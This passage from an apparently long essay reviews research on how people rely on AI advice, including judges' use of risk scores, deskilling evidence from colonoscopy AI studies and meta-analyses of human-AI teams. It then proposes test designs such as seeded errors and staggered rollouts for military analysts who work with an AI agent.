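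The hotline fits the laboratory evidence, since people in the targeting tasks also seemed to resist wrong advice more when they could check it. An analyst is in a similar position to the hotline staff when they can replay the intercepted calls, but not when they see only the agent's summary.

Judges who receive risk scores also use them selectively. In the research that De-Arteaga and colleagues review, the scores reduced the number of people jailed before trial by less than reformers had hoped, or not at all, largely because judges varied so much in how closely they followed the scores. Judges in Kentucky overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for black defendants than for white ones. In Maryland, where human errors had made some sentencing recommendations incorrect, judges tended to follow those that were too lenient for violent offences and to discount those that were too harsh.

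An experiment that reports only how often people follow advice on average would miss these differences. Field data are also incomplete, because nobody can observe whether a defendant who stayed in jail would have committed a crime if released. So researchers can see that a judge overrode a score, but often can't tell whether that was a mistake.

### Does routine use of AI erode skill?

An experiment that lasts an hour can't show what happens to people who work with an AI for months. The best-known evidence on this comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI systems can mark possible polyps on the screen as the doctor works. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) summarises a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres that introduced such a system but continued to do some examinations without it. The researchers compared 795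 unassisted examinations from the three months before the AI was introduced with 648 from the three months after. The 19 doctors found a cancer or an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones.

The doctors had on average 28 years' experience, so they had already learned the skill. But the patients also differed between the two periods, and Zhou cautions that statistical adjustment may not have removed the effect of that difference. The study didn't report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in this study.

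*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used an AI, and measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | Without AI afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish doctors (adenomas or cancers) | 28.4% | Not compared | 22.4% |
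| Norwegian doctors, experienced (polyps) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norwegian doctors, inexperienced (polyps) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps while they had the AI. Once it was gone, neither group differed significantly from where it had started, after adjustment for differences between patients. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about another colonoscopy study, also describes that study's findings as reassuring. But the Norwegian trial can't rule out a loss of skill. Its margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. Some of the inexperienced doctors also did fewer than 20 examinations in the last phase.

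The two studies also examined slightly different situations, since the Polish doctors switched between working with and without the AI, while the Norwegian doctors stopped using it altogether. Doctors who still use the AI for some patients may look less carefully when they work without it, then become careful again once it is gone for good. The Polish result could therefore reflect a temporary lapse in attention rather than a lasting loss of skill.

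Even if the Polish result is right, removing the AI wouldn't necessarily help patients. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with an AI and 36.7% without one. Suppose a clinic's detection rate rose 8 percentage points when the AI was on and fell 6 when it was off. The clinic would find more adenomas overall if it used the AI in more than 43% of examinations. For the analyst, a similar loss would matter most when the agent is unavailable or an enemy has compromised it, which may also be when the decisions are hardest.

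### Are people and AI better together?

The largest attempts to pool these experiments test whether a person with an AI does better than either would alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed each result as *Hedges' g*, the difference between two average scores measured in standard deviations, which describe how widely individual scores vary.

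People with an AI did considerably better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The shortfall was larger when the AI alone did better than the person alone (g = −0.54), but when the person did better, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. They cite an experiment that used the same interface for several tasks, in two of which the AI was right 73% of the time. People got 81% of bird pictures right alone and 90% with the AI. With fake hotel reviews, they scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was below the AI's own 73%.

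This analysis mostly covered AI systems from before the spread of chatbots. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse newer experiments, all of which involved generative AI. The October 2026 version draws on 1,955 results from 420 papers. On average, people with an AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever performed better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 results, because few of the experiments tested the AI alone. The researchers checked small samples of the agents' work themselves and acknowledge that errors could remain.

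The gap persisted even though the AI systems and most of the experiments were new, so it probably isn't limited to a few tasks or to older software. This doesn't mean that every workplace would do better with the person or the AI alone, because results varied greatly between experiments, and Vaccaro and colleagues warn that researchers may not have studied the arrangements people use in practice. In over 95% of the earlier combinations, the person received the AI's input and then made the final decision. The newer analysis found better results when people and AI divided the work. For the convoy, this might mean letting the agent count vehicles while the analyst concentrates on what the passengers are doing.

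In the newer analysis, crowd workers also gained less from AI than other participants did. Most experiments on appropriate reliance use crowd workers, so these experiments may underestimate how much professionals would gain. But experiments with professionals also tend to use different tasks and AI systems, and the analysis can't separate the effects of participants, tasks and systems.

### The case for simple tasks

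Simple tasks let researchers answer questions that field studies can't. No agency could give each analyst an agent matched to their own ability, or switch a real decision between trivial and serious. Introzzi built two advisers for each participant, one about as accurate as that participant and one 20 percentage points better. In the first experiment, people moved 35% of the way towards the equally accurate adviser and 49% towards the better one, and their final accuracy was 45% with the former and 55% with the latter. The same experiment also varied the stakes, and found that the quality of the adviser mattered far more than the size of the reward.

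Experiments can also introduce errors that would be unethical to introduce in real work. De-Arteaga and colleagues could study wrong risk scores only because the county's software had malfunctioned. They couldn't choose which scores were wrong or take away the staff's access to records, so they couldn't tell how much that access helped.

Simple tasks are also cheap. Haduong and Smith tested three kinds of pressure with three ways of presenting advice, and paid their 302 participants around $5,000 in total, or about $33 an hour for roughly half an hour's work. Johnson created the block creatures because studies with real experts are often too expensive to repeat. With these creatures, researchers can generate thousands of new cases, make the symptoms harder to see, and give the AI a particular weakness. An organisation could use such tasks, or Connect Four, to discard poor designs before testing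 the better ones with analysts.

The psychologist Douglas Mook defended artificial experiments in 1983, arguing that many of them test whether something can happen, or whether a theory is right about why, rather than predict how often it happens in ordinary life. The maze experiments, for example, support the theory that people check advice more when checking is easy, although the rate at which people follow an AI through a maze matters little in itself.

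This defence works for comparing designs only if the better design in the laboratory is also better at work, though the exact percentages can differ. For example, a new display that halves the number of wrong labels students accept may also halve the much smaller number that analysts accept. But working conditions can reverse which design is better. A display that makes people wait 30 seconds for advice might help a student with 20 cases but be useless to an analyst with 200, who would soon look for a way to avoid the wait.

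### Building better stand-ins

Researchers could study rare errors without asking anyone to complete thousands of trials. If 1,000 people each judged 100 convoys, and the agent was wrong about one convoy per person, the experiment would yield 1,000 errors at a realistic rate. That is enough to estimate the share of errors people catch, to within about three percentage points. Placing the error early for some people and late for others would show whether people become less careful after a long run of good advice. The errors should come from a real agent, so that they occur in the kinds of cases it tends to get wrong.

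An agency could also add *seeded errors*, deliberate mistakes whose correct answers are known, to its analysts' normal work. Airport security already uses a similar method. Software inserts images of fictional weapons into X-rays of real luggage, then notifies the screener that the image was inserted. At two seeded errors a day, an analyst would see 100 in 50 working days, enough to estimate the share they catch to within about ten percentage points.

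Seeding errors would be safer in archived cases than in a live strike, where the software would need to withdraw every planted label before anyone could act on it. Seeding also changes what it measures. If an agent makes two mistakes in 200 recommendations, planting two more would double the error rate. Analysts who know about the test may be more alert than usual, and the results would then overestimate how many ordinary errors they catch.

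Exercises with serving analysts could include the colleagues, orders and adversaries that laboratory tasks leave out. One team could analyse the convoy and report to a commander while an opposing team tried to mislead it with planted messages. The organisers could randomly assign teams to different versions of the agent and allow "unknown" as an answer. For judgments with no correct answer, they could use the design of the farming-cooperative trial. The main obstacle is the number of people needed. Members of a team influence one another, so 30 teams of five analysts provide closer to 30 independent results than 150.

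Studying loss of skill takes months or years. An agency that can't give a new agent to every unit at once could draw lots to decide which units get it first, and use those still waiting as a comparison group. The Polish and Norwegian colonoscopy studies had no such group, so changes in patients or working practices could have affected their results. Each month, analysts in all units could also judge a set of old cases without the agent. If scores fell only in the units that had it, the agent would be the likely cause, and the agency would know how well those analysts could work without it.
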